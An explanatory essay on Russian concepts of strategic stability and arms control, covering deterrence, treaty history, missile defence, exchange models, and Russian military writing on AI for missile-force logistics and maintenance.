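# Artificial intelligence in Russian analysis of strategic stability and arms control

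## What do Russian analysts mean by strategic stability?

Russian specialists use the concept of strategic stability to judge the nuclear relationship between Russia and the United States and the arms control treaties between them. In its narrow sense, it means a balance of strategic nuclear forces in which neither side has an incentive to strike first. In a broader sense, which developed later, it means the general durability of political and military relations between states. When a new weapon or technology appears, Russian analysts ask whether it could change strategic stability. Over the decades they have asked this about missile defence, accurate non-nuclear missiles, space weapons and cyberattack, and only since the late 2010s about artificial intelligence (AI). New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, and the negotiators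 of any successor treaty would have to decide which of these technologies to take into account.

### Deterrence and the disarming strike

Nuclear deterrence rests on the threat that an attack would bring a reply so destructive that no gain could be worth it. The threat is credible only if enough weapons would survive the attack to deliver that reply. A disarming strike is a first strike that aims to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used. The retaliatory capability is the force that would survive such a strike and could still reach its targets. Missile defence matters because an attacker with good interceptors might hope to stop the few missiles that remain.

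*What Factors Affect Strategic Stability* (Savelyev and Alexandria, 2022) traces both deterrence and strategic stability to the United States. As the US and Soviet arsenals drew level, each side could inflict unacceptable damage even after absorbing an attack on its forces, so nuclear war made no sense for either. Moscow took longer to accept this, according to a 2016 study for the Carnegie Endowment by Alexei Arbatov, who heads the Center for International Security at IMEMO, the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for world economy and international relations. He writes that the thinking of Robert McNamara, US defense secretary for most of the 1960s, underlay mutual deterrence and arms control until the late 1990s, but that Soviet leaders came to similar conclusions much later, even in their public statements, and Soviet military planning lagged further behind.

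A strategic balance can be equal in numbers and still be unstable. Suppose that each side has 100 missiles in silos, each missile carries ten warheads, and two warheads are enough to destroy a silo. An attacker could then destroy all 100 of the opponent's missiles with 200 warheads from 20 missiles, and keep 80 missiles in reserve. If each missile carried a single warhead, the same attack would take 200 missiles, twice as many as the attacker owns. The two sides are equal in both cases, but only the missiles with ten warheads give an advantage to the side that strikes first. Mizin and Sergeev (2018), in *Modern Concepts of Strategic Stability*, also distinguish strategic balance from strategic stability, and stress that stability gave Soviet and American negotiators a basis for their talks.

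A state can protect its retaliatory capability by putting missiles on submarines or mobile launchers, which are hard to find. Silos have been vulnerable since the 1980s, as Arbatov explained in an interview with Anufriev (2024), *Past treaties have fulfilled their purpose*. A state that relies on them must either strike first or launch before the incoming warheads explode. To launch in time, it needs an early warning system of satellites, radars and command posts to detect a missile attack. Its leaders would have minutes to decide, or seconds, as Vladimir Putin once put it. Warning systems sometimes raise false alarms, and an enemy may attack them.

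The Russian term for this kind of reply, *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, is used often, but its meaning is not fully settled. Anufriev put to Arbatov the view of Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, that in Soviet times some enemy warheads had to land before the missiles were launched. Podvig's source was a veteran of the Soviet defence industry. Anufriev suggested that Putin's statements now describe launch on warning alone. Arbatov answered that warheads would reach the northern bases first, so part of the force would probably launch after explosions had begun, and submarines and mobile missiles would launch later still. The effect of a faster or less reliable warning system depends directly on how much Russia relies on warning and how much on weapons that can survive an attack.

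### The June 1990 statement

The treaties of the 1970s rested on "equality and equal security", which in practice meant rough numerical parity. By the 1980s, missiles with many warheads had made parity an insufficient guide, as the silo arithmetic shows. On 1 June 1990, during Mikhail Gorbachev's visit to the United States, the Soviet and US governments issued a joint statement on the talks to follow the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which was then nearly complete.

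In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (1990), held by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, the two sides said they would seek agreements that "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike". They would reduce the concentration of warheads on missiles and bombers and give priority to highly survivable systems. They would also seek "an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses", a subject on which the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty already bound them. Later in the statement, they promised further measures to prevent nuclear war caused by accident, miscalculation, terrorism or "unexpected technological breakthrough".

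Russian authors routinely cite this document as the definition of strategic stability. Viktor Koltunov, a retired major general who was deputy chief of the General Staff's treaty department, objects that it contains no definition and that nobody at the time was trying to write one. He is right about the wording. *Global Stability in the Nuclear World* (2021) puts a formal definition in quotation marks, "the state of strategic relations between the parties that removes incentives", but that sentence does not appear in the English text of the statement. Arbatov, who advised the Soviet delegation at the START talks, conceded to Anufriev that the document is convoluted, a compromise between two states and probably between factions inside each. He holds that a careful reader can still recover a definition, since every measure in it either makes a disarming strike harder or protects the ability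 to retaliate. That is a fair reconstruction, though it comes from a participant and later authors made it neater.

A larger gap is that neither government explained the word "incentive". Savelyev and Alexandria report that most experts inferred its meaning from deterrence theory: one side has an incentive when it acquires the ability to carry out a disarming strike. This reading suits calculation, because analysts can count warheads, silos and interceptors. Yet a government might also strike first because it fears that its own forces are about to be attacked. Arbatov (2022), in *Updating the concept of strategic stability*, allows for this motive when he writes that weapons that threaten the other side's forces and command systems "provoke preemption". He would also extend the 1990 formula to any first use of nuclear weapons, however limited.

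Sergei Karaganov and Dmitry Suslov, of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, doubt that the formula is worth extending. Their *New Understanding and Ways to Strengthen Multilateral Strategic Stability* (2019) argues that no nuclear power now intends a surprise attack, and that the temptation to use nuclear weapons would arise during a non-nuclear war. The disagreement matters for any technology that would not help an attacker destroy a single missile but might lead a government to misread its opponent's actions. Such a technology may matter a great deal if "incentive" includes fear, but hardly matters if the word means only capability.

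The formula was vague, but by Arbatov's account it did guide treaty work. He told Anufriev that over the three decades from START I to the implementation of New START, the two countries' strategic warheads fell to a seventh of their earlier number and their delivery vehicles to a third. Up to 70 per cent of the warheads, he said, are now on submarines or, in Russia's case, also on mobile launchers. It is hard to say how much of this the concept caused, because the Cold War ended in the same years. In his own memo, Arbatov says both countries have departed from the formula. He writes that American missile defence conflicts with the principle on offence and defence, and that Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat, conflicts with the principles on warhead concentration and survivability.

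### The narrow sense and the broad sense

Negotiators and most treaty specialists keep to the narrow sense and count only what affects a first strike or the response to it. Savelyev and Alexandria write that the original list included only offensive forces, missile defence, air defence and anti-submarine defence. Analysts call a weapon or technology on such a list a military-technical factor. The list can grow without changing the concept. For example, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general, notes Putin's argument that long-range non-nuclear precision weapons could make a disarming strike possible. If Putin is right, these weapons belong on the list for the same reason as nuclear missiles.

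The broad sense has a different origin. Suslov (2020), in *S – Strategic Stability*, writes that the term entered Russian foreign policy language around 1990 and that Moscow soon tied its great-power status to it. As politicians applied the term to more and more subjects, it became almost a synonym for security in many texts. Savelyev and Alexandria prefer to call this broad sense the "sustainability of political-military relations" and suspect that the older term spread because it was convenient.

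Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, used the term in its broad sense in an official joint statement on 25 June 2016, annexed to the UN's *Letter from the Representatives of China and the Russian Federation* (2016). They described strategic stability as a state of international relations in which governments respect the UN Charter, stay out of one another's politics, keep their forces at the minimum they need and refrain from expanding alliances in ways that others find threatening. They rejected treating it as a purely military matter of nuclear weapons. The statement seems to contradict Savelyev and Alexandria's remark that China does not use the term in official rhetoric.

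China and Russia returned to the subject in the *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (Chinese Foreign Ministry, 2025), which covers topics from alliances and missile defence to biological weapons and the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China. It has one short paragraph on AI, about the need for further cooperation over its military uses. It also warns of "decapitating and disarming strikes", so officials who use the broad sense of strategic stability have not given up the narrow one.

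In a report that followed a closed discussion at the Foreign Ministry on 21 May 2019, Karaganov and Suslov define "multilateral strategic stability" more exactly, as a condition in which the nuclear powers can prevent any military clash with one another, deliberate or not, because any clash could grow into a global nuclear war. Traditionalists at the discussion wanted to keep the absence of incentives for nuclear war at the core of the definition and extend it to China and other nuclear states. In their view, a non-nuclear war between nuclear powers would not breach strategic stability. Karaganov and Suslov replied that no mechanism guarantees that such a war would stay non-nuclear.

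The narrow and broad senses of strategic stability treat cyberattacks differently. According to the same report, the experts thought that existing cyber tools could cripple a country's power, water and transport, and could probably also disable the satellites of an early warning system. In the narrow sense, only the attack on the satellites counts, since a state that cannot see incoming missiles may lose some of the forces it would retaliate with, or may strike early because it assumes a full attack has begun. A blackout does not affect the missiles and submarines, but it counts in the broad sense because it could start a war. Stability in the broad sense cannot be calculated, however, and Karaganov and Suslov themselves say that no formula could express the "weight" of cyber weapons relative to nuclear forces.

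In *Strategic Stability*, the IMEMO researcher Bogdanov (2022) distinguishes the basic principle of strategic stability from its applied version. The principle is that nuclear deterrence should hold in any realistic scenario, but planners cannot work out what to do from this alone. For force calculations and treaties, specialists need an applied version fitted to the most dangerous trends of the day, such as the one the 1990 statement provided for the late 1980s. On this view, new technology is a reason to revise the applied version but not to abandon the principle. Dmitry Stefanovich, also of IMEMO, uses the term in both senses in *Strategic stability at 30+ years* (2021), to mean a low likelihood of large-scale war between great powers and also a tangible state of their strategic forces.

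### Who the analysts are

Russian analysts of strategic stability form a small circle. Most of the civilian authors work in Moscow, at IMEMO, Moscow State University, the Higher School of Economics and the PIR Center, a non-governmental institute that specialises in nuclear non-proliferation. Two other centres, the university MGIMO and the Diplomatic Academy, belong to the Foreign Ministry. MGIMO's press published Stefanovich's article. The same few Russian names recur in the survey of earlier work in Alexandria (2023), *Limitation of Nuclear Arms in Russian-American Strategic Relations*, a Moscow State University dissertation that Savelyev supervised. They include Arbatov, Dvorkin, Savelyev himself and Andrei Kokoshin, a former deputy defence minister.

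Military authors work at the Defence Ministry's research institutes, publish in journals such as *Voennaya Mysl* (Military Thought), and have little contact with civilian analysts. Some retired officers later join the civilian debate. Dvorkin, for example, did so after running the institute that does research for the Strategic Missile Forces, which operate Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles.

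Serving officials seldom publish analysis under their own names, but they attend the meetings. The 2019 discussion included both independent and government specialists, but the published list names only independent experts who agreed to be named. The respondents to Savelyev and Alexandria's anonymous questionnaire give some idea of the mix. Of the twenty, eighteen held advanced degrees, at least a third had taken part in official arms control negotiations, and four were generals. Savelyev and Alexandria take their answers to reflect the views of much of the military-political elite. Twenty people whom the researchers chose for their standing in the field are a small sample for such a broad claim, although such people do have influence in a field this size.

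### Artificial intelligence and older automation

Karaganov and Suslov do not define AI in their paragraph on it, and the term can be applied to almost any military computer. For studying nuclear risk, it is more useful to define AI narrowly as software that uses patterns it has extracted from data to recognise objects, make forecasts or recommend actions. Older automation instead follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. This definition includes programs that find missile launchers in satellite images and language models that summarise intelligence reports, but excludes a computer that calculates a missile's path from radar readings and the laws of motion.

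Nuclear forces used automation long before they used AI. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Engineers could look for the fault in such a system by checking its sensors and rules. A trained model is harder to check because its behaviour depends on the examples it learned from, and nobody has records of a real nuclear attack to train it on.

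The distinction also helps in reading Russian claims. Some participants in the 2019 discussion expected AI to strengthen early warning by calculating the speed and trajectory of missiles more accurately, which conventional computers already do. Others expected it to help reconnaissance find mobile missiles and submarines, which requires sorting through large amounts of ambiguous data, and learned patterns are more useful for that task. Using AI is also different from removing people from a decision, since a simple timer can fire a weapon without anyone's consent, while an elaborate AI system may only advise the officer who makes the decision.

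## How did weapons technology enter the Russian assessments?

Soviet and Russian analysts added weapons to the list of military-technical factors one by one, usually after an American programme made a new way of weakening Soviet retaliation look feasible. At first the list covered weapons that could destroy nuclear forces before launch or stop their warheads in flight. By the 1980s analysts also counted anything that could disrupt command systems or shorten the time leaders had to decide. Arbatov, quoted by Bogdanov, explains this attention to hardware by arguing that the technical characteristics of weapons and their control systems determine war plans, so a nuclear war would result more from doctrine and technology than from foreign policy.

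### Accuracy and multiple warheads

In the late 1960s, numerical parity was enough for stability. Intercontinental missiles carried single warheads of modest accuracy, so an attacker would use at least one missile for every missile destroyed. Submarine missiles were less accurate, but they could hit cities, which guaranteed retaliation. Negotiators only had to count launchers, which they could do without sending inspectors to the other country. Bogdanov is tempted to call these years a "golden age", though he regards the match between parity and stability as a one-off product of the weapons and politics of the time. Even so, around the turn of the 1970s Soviet specialists fought over how well silos would protect missiles in different war scenarios, a dispute that became known as the "little civil war".

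Multiple warheads that could each hit a separate target ended the match. In the silo example given earlier, the attacker needed only a fifth of its force. With *m* warheads per missile the share is 2/*m*, and Bogdanov calculates that even three warheads reduce it to two thirds. A missile that carries more warheads than an attacker needs to destroy it is also a tempting target, so its owner has a reason to launch it early in a crisis.

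Better guidance made this worse. The standard formula for a warhead's ability to destroy a hardened target has explosive yield to the power 2/3 on top and the square of the miss distance underneath:

*K* = *Y*^(2/3) / *d*²

Halving the miss distance *d* multiplies *K* by four. Getting the same gain from yield *Y* alone would require a warhead eight times as powerful. A missile force could therefore become far more dangerous to silos without any change in its launchers, warheads or yield.

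Arbatov, Vasilyev and Kokoshin (1987) set out the Soviet view of these changes in *Nuclear Weapons and Strategic Stability*, a two-part article for a journal of the USSR Academy of Sciences. JPRS, a US government translation service, published it in English the next year. In the second part, they blame the United States for being first to deploy multiple warheads on a large scale and say that Moscow had no choice but to follow. They keep to this official line throughout, but their technical reasoning does not depend on who started the arms race.

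The 1990 understanding addressed the problem by calling for fewer warheads on each missile. According to Bogdanov, the average number of warheads on a land-based intercontinental missile fell from 4.73 in the Soviet Union in 1991 to 2.58 in Russia in 2021, and from 2.45 to one in the United States over the same period. But the 1990 statement did not take into account that submarine missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy silos at about that time. *Nuclear Arms Reduction*, a study of about 1997 by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, a Moscow physics institute, makes a similar complaint about START I. It argues that American negotiators defended submarine missiles as weapons of retaliation, although the Trident II could hit hardened targets as well as cities.

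### Missile defence and the ABM Treaty

Missile defence differed from the first items on the list because interceptors destroy neither silos nor cities. An early argument against it was its cost. Bogdanov cites a 1964 Pentagon study which found that a state could offset its opponent's defences by improving its own missiles for a third of what the defences cost. The 1972 ABM Treaty sharply limited both sides' defences and had no expiry date. Savelyev and Alexandria read the treaty as official recognition by both governments that missile defence had a special influence on stability.

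Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), announced in 1983, reopened the subject with plans for interceptors in space. The 1987 article explains why even a poor shield would matter. About 400 warheads of roughly a megaton each would be enough to devastate some 200 Soviet or American centres, which held a quarter or more of the population and up to 70 per cent of industry. Each side had about 10,000 warheads, so a shield that stopped 40 to 60 per cent of them would be useless against a full first strike, because at least 4,000 would get through. But if the shield's owner struck first and left the other side with 1,000 warheads, a shield that was 60 per cent effective would let through only 400, which is right at the threshold. Arbatov, Vasilyev and Kokoshin do not make this last calculation, but they reach the same conclusion. They call the attacker's hope of blocking a weakened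 reply a "dangerous illusion", though it could still affect stability if a government acted on it.

They also objected that a space-based defence would be hard to verify. Offensive nuclear weapons are so destructive that small technical differences between them hardly matter. The performance of a space-based defence, however, would depend on small differences in, for example, the accuracy of its sensors and the reliability of its battle-management computers, which neither satellites nor inspectors on the ground could easily check. The article recommends that the Soviet Union respond with ways to defeat such a defence rather than build its own.

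The argument revived when the United States planned a national missile defence at the end of the 1990s. *ABM/NMD and the START Process* (Timerbaev, 2000) appeared alongside other contributions in an autumn issue of the PIR Center's journal that dealt with missile defence, nuclear parity and the future of the treaties. In December 2001 George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. According to Bogdanov, Bush dismissed deterrence as a grim theory and said cooperation had replaced mutual assured destruction. Russian analysts who thought the two countries still deterred each other had lost the agreement that kept missile defence a small factor.

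Missile defence then became part of Russia's joint diplomacy with China. Putin and Xi signed a statement on strategic stability in June 2016. According to Shine's news report *China, Russia agree strategic stability vow*, the two presidents complained that some countries and alliances were seeking decisive advantage in military and related technology, which they listed among the "negative factors" affecting stability. They also objected to the unilateral deployment of anti-missile systems. In *Working Together to Maintain Global Strategic Stability and Promote World Peace*, the Chinese official Zhang presented a second statement, from June 2019, as proof of trust between the two countries.

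The May 2025 statement, on the Chinese Foreign Ministry website, is more exact about the mechanism. It describes a first strike with precision weapons, alone or combined with nuclear ones, after which missile and air defences would "repel a radically weakened retaliatory strike". This is the 1987 argument, except that precision weapons now take over part of the nuclear missiles' role. The two governments had in mind the American "Golden Dome" programme, a plan for layered defences, including interceptors in orbit, against missiles of every kind.

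Not all Russian military authors rate the danger so highly. Bogdanov cites a 2022 article in which Sukhorutchenko and Kreidin judge the American system almost useless against a Russian retaliatory strike and suited to threats from smaller nuclear states. But a Colonel Kreidin also co-wrote a 2019 article in *Voennaya Mysl* that proposes attacking the system. As Massicot (2021) describes the proposal in *Lengthening the bridge*, a review for the NATO Defense College, Russia would use conventional weapons during a non-nuclear war to destroy American interceptors at sea, so that enough of its own warheads could get through later. The two positions are compatible if the proposed attack is a precaution against future improvements to the system, but they give very different impressions of how much missile defence has changed the balance so far.

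### Submarines, bombers and the time to decide

Anti-submarine and air defences weaken retaliation by attacking the submarines and bombers that missiles designed to destroy silos cannot reach. In 1987, Arbatov, Vasilyev and Kokoshin considered submarines at sea virtually invulnerable and expected bombers on alert to take off in time. But they warned that new anti-submarine weapons and air defences might reduce the force of retaliation, and they described Soviet proposals for ocean zones in which neither side would hunt the other's missile submarines. The Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat had recommended talks on the subject in 1984. These factors later received less attention. No respondent to Savelyev and Alexandria's survey named air defence, and only one named anti-submarine defence.

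Another American programme of the 1980s made time a factor in the calculation. The Pershing II, a nuclear missile that the United States based in West Germany, would reach its targets in 8 to 12 minutes, compared with 25 to 30 for an intercontinental missile. Soviet leaders might not have time to order a launch, even though their missiles would be no easier to destroy in their silos. Stealth bombers and cruise missiles could also shorten the warning time, because radar detects them poorly.

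Later Russian estimates show how short the time for a response was. *The Russian Federation's Strategic Nuclear Forces*, another chapter of the study by the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies at MIPT, puts the warning from ground radars at 10 to 15 minutes before impact if the system is on full alert, and describes this as enough time for a launch. In simulations by a Russian institute, published by the American research group IEER, the political leadership had three to four minutes to decide. Missiles in silos could then launch within about a minute, while those on submarines needed up to 15 minutes.

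Many Western experts of the 1980s saw improved warning and command systems as an obvious remedy. Arbatov, Vasilyev and Kokoshin agreed that such systems would make accidental or unauthorised launches less likely, but added that an opponent might see them as preparation for fighting a nuclear war, since a state that hoped to win one would need to keep control of its forces. They wanted the two governments to study together which improvements would help. In the same article, they welcomed some uncertainty about whether an attack would work, because a planner who doubted its success was less likely to recommend it. Nobody could rehearse an attack on a thousand silos, and computer simulation could not remove the uncertainty about its results.

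The Soviet authors also supported the halving of strategic forces that Moscow had proposed at the Reykjavik summit in 1986, with cuts to land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. They held that each side could keep a reliable deterrent with far fewer weapons. This would require agreements on defences and on the vulnerability of the remaining weapons, as well as a ceiling on their number. A smaller force has less to spare if one part of it fails. The MIPT study likewise warns that after deep reductions even minor weaknesses in a treaty's text could give one side a significant advantage.

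### Precision, space and cyber weapons

Accurate non-nuclear weapons first entered the arms control debate because conventional missiles were hard to tell from nuclear ones. The United States developed nuclear and conventional versions of its Tomahawk cruise missile in a single programme and had produced more than 4,000 by 1997. According to the MIPT study, the versions were indistinguishable and to some degree convertible, so a stock of conventional missiles might conceal a nuclear reserve. START I did not count these missiles. Instead, the parties made political statements that neither would deploy more than 880 nuclear-armed ones at sea.

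The concern changed as conventional missiles became accurate enough to threaten nuclear forces. Its main source was prompt global strike, an American project of the 2000s to hit a target anywhere in the world within about an hour without nuclear warheads. According to Bogdanov, Russian researchers have repeatedly shown that conventional weapons alone could not carry out a disarming strike. He thinks it is more useful to ask how many additional launchers they would destroy in a combined attack, with nuclear warheads used against the hardest targets. The claim that conventional weapons would add to a nuclear strike is weaker than the one Russian officials often make about precision weapons, and easier to defend.

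Russia has meanwhile built precision weapons of its own. Kokoshin had been developing the idea of "pre-nuclear deterrence" since the 1990s, in which limited strikes with precision weapons would warn an opponent before anyone used a nuclear one. The idea influenced the official military doctrine of 2014. The officers Massicot reviews treat American long-range precision strikes as a standard threat and Russian ones as a means of preventing escalation. The technology is the same, so an exchange model would represent both in the same way.

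Space weapons came onto the list with SDI. Arbatov, Vasilyev and Kokoshin expected orbital interceptors to double as weapons against the other side's own space defences. Later authors paid more attention to satellites as targets. Bogdanov explains that the same satellites may now serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack meant to win a conventional battle could damage nuclear command and control and lead to nuclear escalation. Bogdanov lists as a separate factor the growth of information systems, especially in orbit, that make mobile missiles harder to hide. Savelyev and Alexandria wrote in 2022 that space weapons "as such do not exist yet", but most of their respondents still included them on the list.

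Cyber weapons have no comparable starting date in the Russian assessments, and no single American programme brought them in. *Nuclear Perils in a New Era*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists cyber warfare, space weapons and non-nuclear strategic arms among the things that make the present arms race different from earlier ones. Natalia Romashkina heads the information security department at IMEMO's arms control centre. A cyberattack might blind early warning satellites or stop an order from reaching intact forces. The 2025 statement connects this to missile defence when it objects to "non-kinetic" means of defeating missiles before launch. Bogdanov puts cyber weapons at the end of his list, with AI, big data and quantum technology, among technologies that are unrelated to nuclear weapons but might affect stability.

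### Three groups of factors

Bogdanov sorts the factors that can disturb stability into three groups. Political-military factors concern relations between states and the number of nuclear powers. Military-technical factors are the weapons and technologies traced above. Military-strategic factors are doctrines, in particular plans for the limited use of nuclear weapons. He matches the groups to the questions of what kind of world order a war would take place in, with which weapons, and under what doctrine.

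During the Cold War the first and third groups changed slowly, so analysts could concentrate on the second. Bogdanov argues that this is no longer reasonable. The rise of China is one example. Two states can have equal numbers of warheads, but if three states each have 1,000, each could face 2,000 from the other two. Numerical parity then no longer works as a rule, even though the weapons have not improved. Arbatov's 2019 study for the Carnegie Endowment gave a further reason to look beyond hardware. He judged the danger of nuclear war to be much greater than in the late 1980s despite thirty years of deep reductions, and warhead counts cannot explain that increase.

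Doctrine poses a different problem. The American strategist Elbridge Colby has proposed that early nuclear strikes in a limited war should avoid the enemy's leadership, strategic forces and command systems, so as not to provoke full retaliation. Every missile on the other side would survive such a strike, so the forces would meet the 1990 standard for survivability even though a nuclear war had begun. Bogdanov infers that the 1990 principles guard against a massive disarming strike but barely address a small strike.

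The same weapon can also have opposite effects under different doctrines. A thin missile defence does little against a full retaliatory strike, but it might stop one or two warheads fired as a warning. The enemy would have to fire more to be sure of getting through, which makes the decision harder, and to that extent the defence discourages first use. Bogdanov suspects that the recent interest in hypersonic missiles comes partly from a wish to restore the option of a single reliable shot. If he is right, no weapon is stabilising or destabilising by nature, and analysts have to specify which scenario they are discussing.

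### How an exchange model works

An exchange model covers a small part of this subject, mainly the military-technical part. The analyst first counts each side's missiles, submarines and bombers, how many warheads they carry, and how many of them are at sea, on the move or ready to fly. The analyst then assigns the attacker's warheads to targets and uses their accuracy, yield and reliability to estimate the chance that each target is destroyed. From the force that survives, the analyst subtracts the weapons that would fail, receive no order or be intercepted, then compares the damage the rest could do with the damage thought sufficient for deterrence.

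Russian military analysts make the comparison for three cases: a first strike, a launch during an enemy attack, and retaliation after one. According to Bogdanov, they regard the balance as stable when the two sides are roughly equal in all three. The most developed versions simulate the exchange many times, varying the assumptions at random. He writes that mathematical treatment of strategic stability has not gone much further because the processes are too complex and the factors too different from one another.

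The 1987 article applies the method to real forces. According to estimates from US Senate hearings, American forces could destroy 60 per cent of Soviet intercontinental missiles, and Soviet forces could destroy 90 per cent of American ones. But these missiles carried only 16 per cent of American strategic weapons, compared with 60 per cent of Soviet ones, so the United States would lose about 14 per cent of its total and the Soviet Union 36 per cent. Another estimate in the article, which covers all strategic weapons, puts the losses at 22 and 42 per cent. After allowing for submarines in port and bombers on airfields, Arbatov, Vasilyev and Kokoshin conclude that each side would lose 35 to 40 per cent and keep 60 to 65. The last step is odd, since adding more vulnerable weapons should have raised the Soviet figure above 42. The slip does not change the broader conclusion that either side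 would retain many times what it needed to inflict unacceptable damage.

The United States learned from its own "window of vulnerability" that a model is only as reliable as its inputs. In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B reviewed the intelligence on Soviet forces and concluded that Moscow was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. In the scenario that followed, some 300 heavy Soviet missiles with ten warheads each would destroy all 1,054 American silos. The arithmetic was sound, with nearly three warheads per silo, but the accuracy figures were wrong. Bogdanov reports that *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) used a Soviet official's papers to show that the Americans had greatly overstated the missiles' accuracy. The formula for a warhead's power against silos divides by the square of the miss distance, so assuming half the true distance makes the warhead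 appear four times as powerful.

Assessments of mobile missiles depend crucially on the chance that an enemy will find them, because their launchers lack the thick concrete that protects silos, whose positions are known. According to the Russian International Affairs Council, the Soviet Union fielded its first mobile intercontinental missile, the Temp-2S, in limited numbers in 1976, and the Topol and Yars descend from it. Bogdanov estimates that mobile launchers made up 23 per cent of the Strategic Missile Forces' launchers in 1991 and 58 per cent in 2021.

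The following figures are illustrative and do not describe the actual Russian force. Take 150 mobile launchers with four warheads each, 600 warheads in all, and suppose that an attacker has an 80 per cent chance of destroying any launcher it finds. If *f* is the share found, the number of launchers that survive is

150 × (1 − 0.8*f*)

and multiplying by four gives the surviving warheads. The table also shows the next stage of the exchange, on the further assumption that missile defences can stop 200 warheads.

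| Share found | Launchers found | Launchers destroyed | Launchers surviving | Warheads surviving | Warheads getting through | Warheads counted by a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 12 | 138 | 552 | 352 | 600 |
| 50% | 75 | 60 | 90 | 360 | 160 | 600 |

Better searching cuts the number of surviving warheads by about a third, from 552 to 360. It cuts the number that get through by more than half, because the interceptors face a smaller retaliatory strike. For every additional ten percentage points of launchers found, the defender loses another 12 launchers and 48 warheads. Chance in individual attacks matters much less. If 75 launchers are found and each attack succeeds or fails independently, the number destroyed would typically vary by only three or four.

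The example leaves out a good deal. A launcher that the attacker finds may drive away before a warhead arrives, some missiles may be launched on warning, and submarines would add to the retaliation. Models that include all forces have so far given reassuring results. A Russian book on arms reductions, sold on the e-book site Litres, reports that under realistic conditions neither Russia nor the United States could destroy the other's retaliatory force.

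The treaty count stays at 600 in both rows because treaties limit what a state owns, not how much of it an enemy can find. Treaty counts have also been wrong about simpler matters, such as how many weapons bombers can carry. In September 1990, START I's rules counted 333 American bombers as carrying 2,112 weapons, although, according to the MIPT study, they could carry 7,260. For START II, the United States accepted a Russian proposal to count the weapons that bombers actually carried. Negotiators cannot make a similar correction for the share of launchers an enemy can find, because that share depends on the enemy's intelligence, which no government would open to inspection.

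## What has the Russian military written about AI in its nuclear forces?

Much of what Russian officers and military engineers have written about AI in the nuclear forces concerns ways to reduce the number of missiles that break down or never receive a launch order, two of the losses in an exchange model. Oleg Shakirov surveyed their work in the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). He drew mainly on military journals for support services, early warning and command, and on international relations journals for strategic stability and arms control. He found that military authors concentrate on technical problems, while writers in the international relations journals consider the diplomatic and political aspects of the same problems.

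### Cybernetics and automated command

Soviet officers approached military computing through cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. In cybernetic terms, a headquarters and its forces form a loop in which reports come in, orders go out, and further reports show whether the orders worked. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare*, trace this thinking into present-day Russian journals. Soviet theorists counted information technology as the third revolution in modern warfare, after mechanisation and nuclear weapons. They and their Russian successors discussed it mostly in terms of the automated system of command and control (ASU in its Russian initials), which covers the planning and management of whole processes as well as the computers.

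The term ASU is very broad. Defense One's *Russia Is Accelerating Its Own Link-Everything Network* (2021) quotes the Russian military encyclopedia, which defines an ASU as a system that automates processes or functions in the command of troops or weapons. A system can meet this definition without any AI, though Defense One calls the concept "AI-linked". According to Puranen and Kukkola, the most developed ASUs are expert systems, which apply rules set in advance by specialists and do not learn.

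The Soviet government created the Strategic Missile Forces on 17 December 1959 and gave them a central command system with its own main staff two weeks later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2020). SatNews' *Russia—New Command System To Be In Place By 2016 (Comms)* (2013) reported that the Russian Defence Ministry had announced a new command system in September 2013. The system, planned for 2016, would send orders digitally to the launch pad, bypassing the levels in between, and allow missiles to be retargeted quickly. Neither sending orders this way nor retargeting missiles requires machine learning.

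The missile forces had an official definition of AI by 2009, when their encyclopedia described military AI as a field of research in which "models, systems, and devices imitate human intellectual activity". Stefanovich quotes the entry in an article for the Russian International Affairs Council. The entry lists three branches of research: knowledge-based systems, neural systems and heuristic search (using rules of thumb to find good solutions without checking every possibility). It also lists three applications for the missile forces: decision support, intelligent weapons (chiefly missile guidance) and expert systems.

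Only one of the three branches, neural systems, clearly fits the narrow definition of AI, so the encyclopedia counts as AI much of what other authors call automation. A Russian statement that the missile forces "use AI" may therefore refer to the kind of program engineers could have written in the 1980s.

### Supplies, spare parts and air conditioning

The best documented proposals concern the upkeep of the missile force. In 2015 Isayev, Filatov, Fyodorov and Grevtsov published a model of an automated logistics system for units with mobile intercontinental missiles, for use in peace and war. According to Stefanovich, they estimated that it would improve the quality of control, keep communications more stable under electronic jamming and greatly reduce the amount of information units had to transmit. These benefits were projected for a proposed design, not measured in a trial with a missile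 unit.

Radio traffic can reveal a launcher on patrol, so if the system reduced the amount of information transmitted as its designers hoped, an enemy might find slightly fewer launchers. This is an inference from their estimate. It is also unclear whether the model contained any AI in the narrow sense, since conventional software can schedule deliveries.

A second study, a 2018 conference abstract by Gaivoronsky, Kartunin and Voytsekhovsky, did use a neural network to help forecast how long the components of a missile system would keep working. Engineers can monitor many signs of wear, but some signs predict failure much better than others, and parts of the same system age at different rates. The model estimated how much weight to give each sign. It was intended for use on different types of the missile forces' weapons and equipment.

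They tested the model in a full-scale experiment on civilian air conditioning. Stefanovich thinks this confirms that the approach is viable. He expects it to save money and help keep the force ready, because Russia still relies on old missile systems whose service lives it has repeatedly extended. The test shows that the method can work on a machine whose parts wear out. It is weaker evidence that the method would work on a missile, which sits for decades and is used only once, so there are few failures to learn from. Still, even a modest improvement in reliability would matter. In the earlier example with 90 surviving launchers, raising the share that work from 80 to 90 per cent would add nine launchers and 36 warheads to a retaliatory strike.

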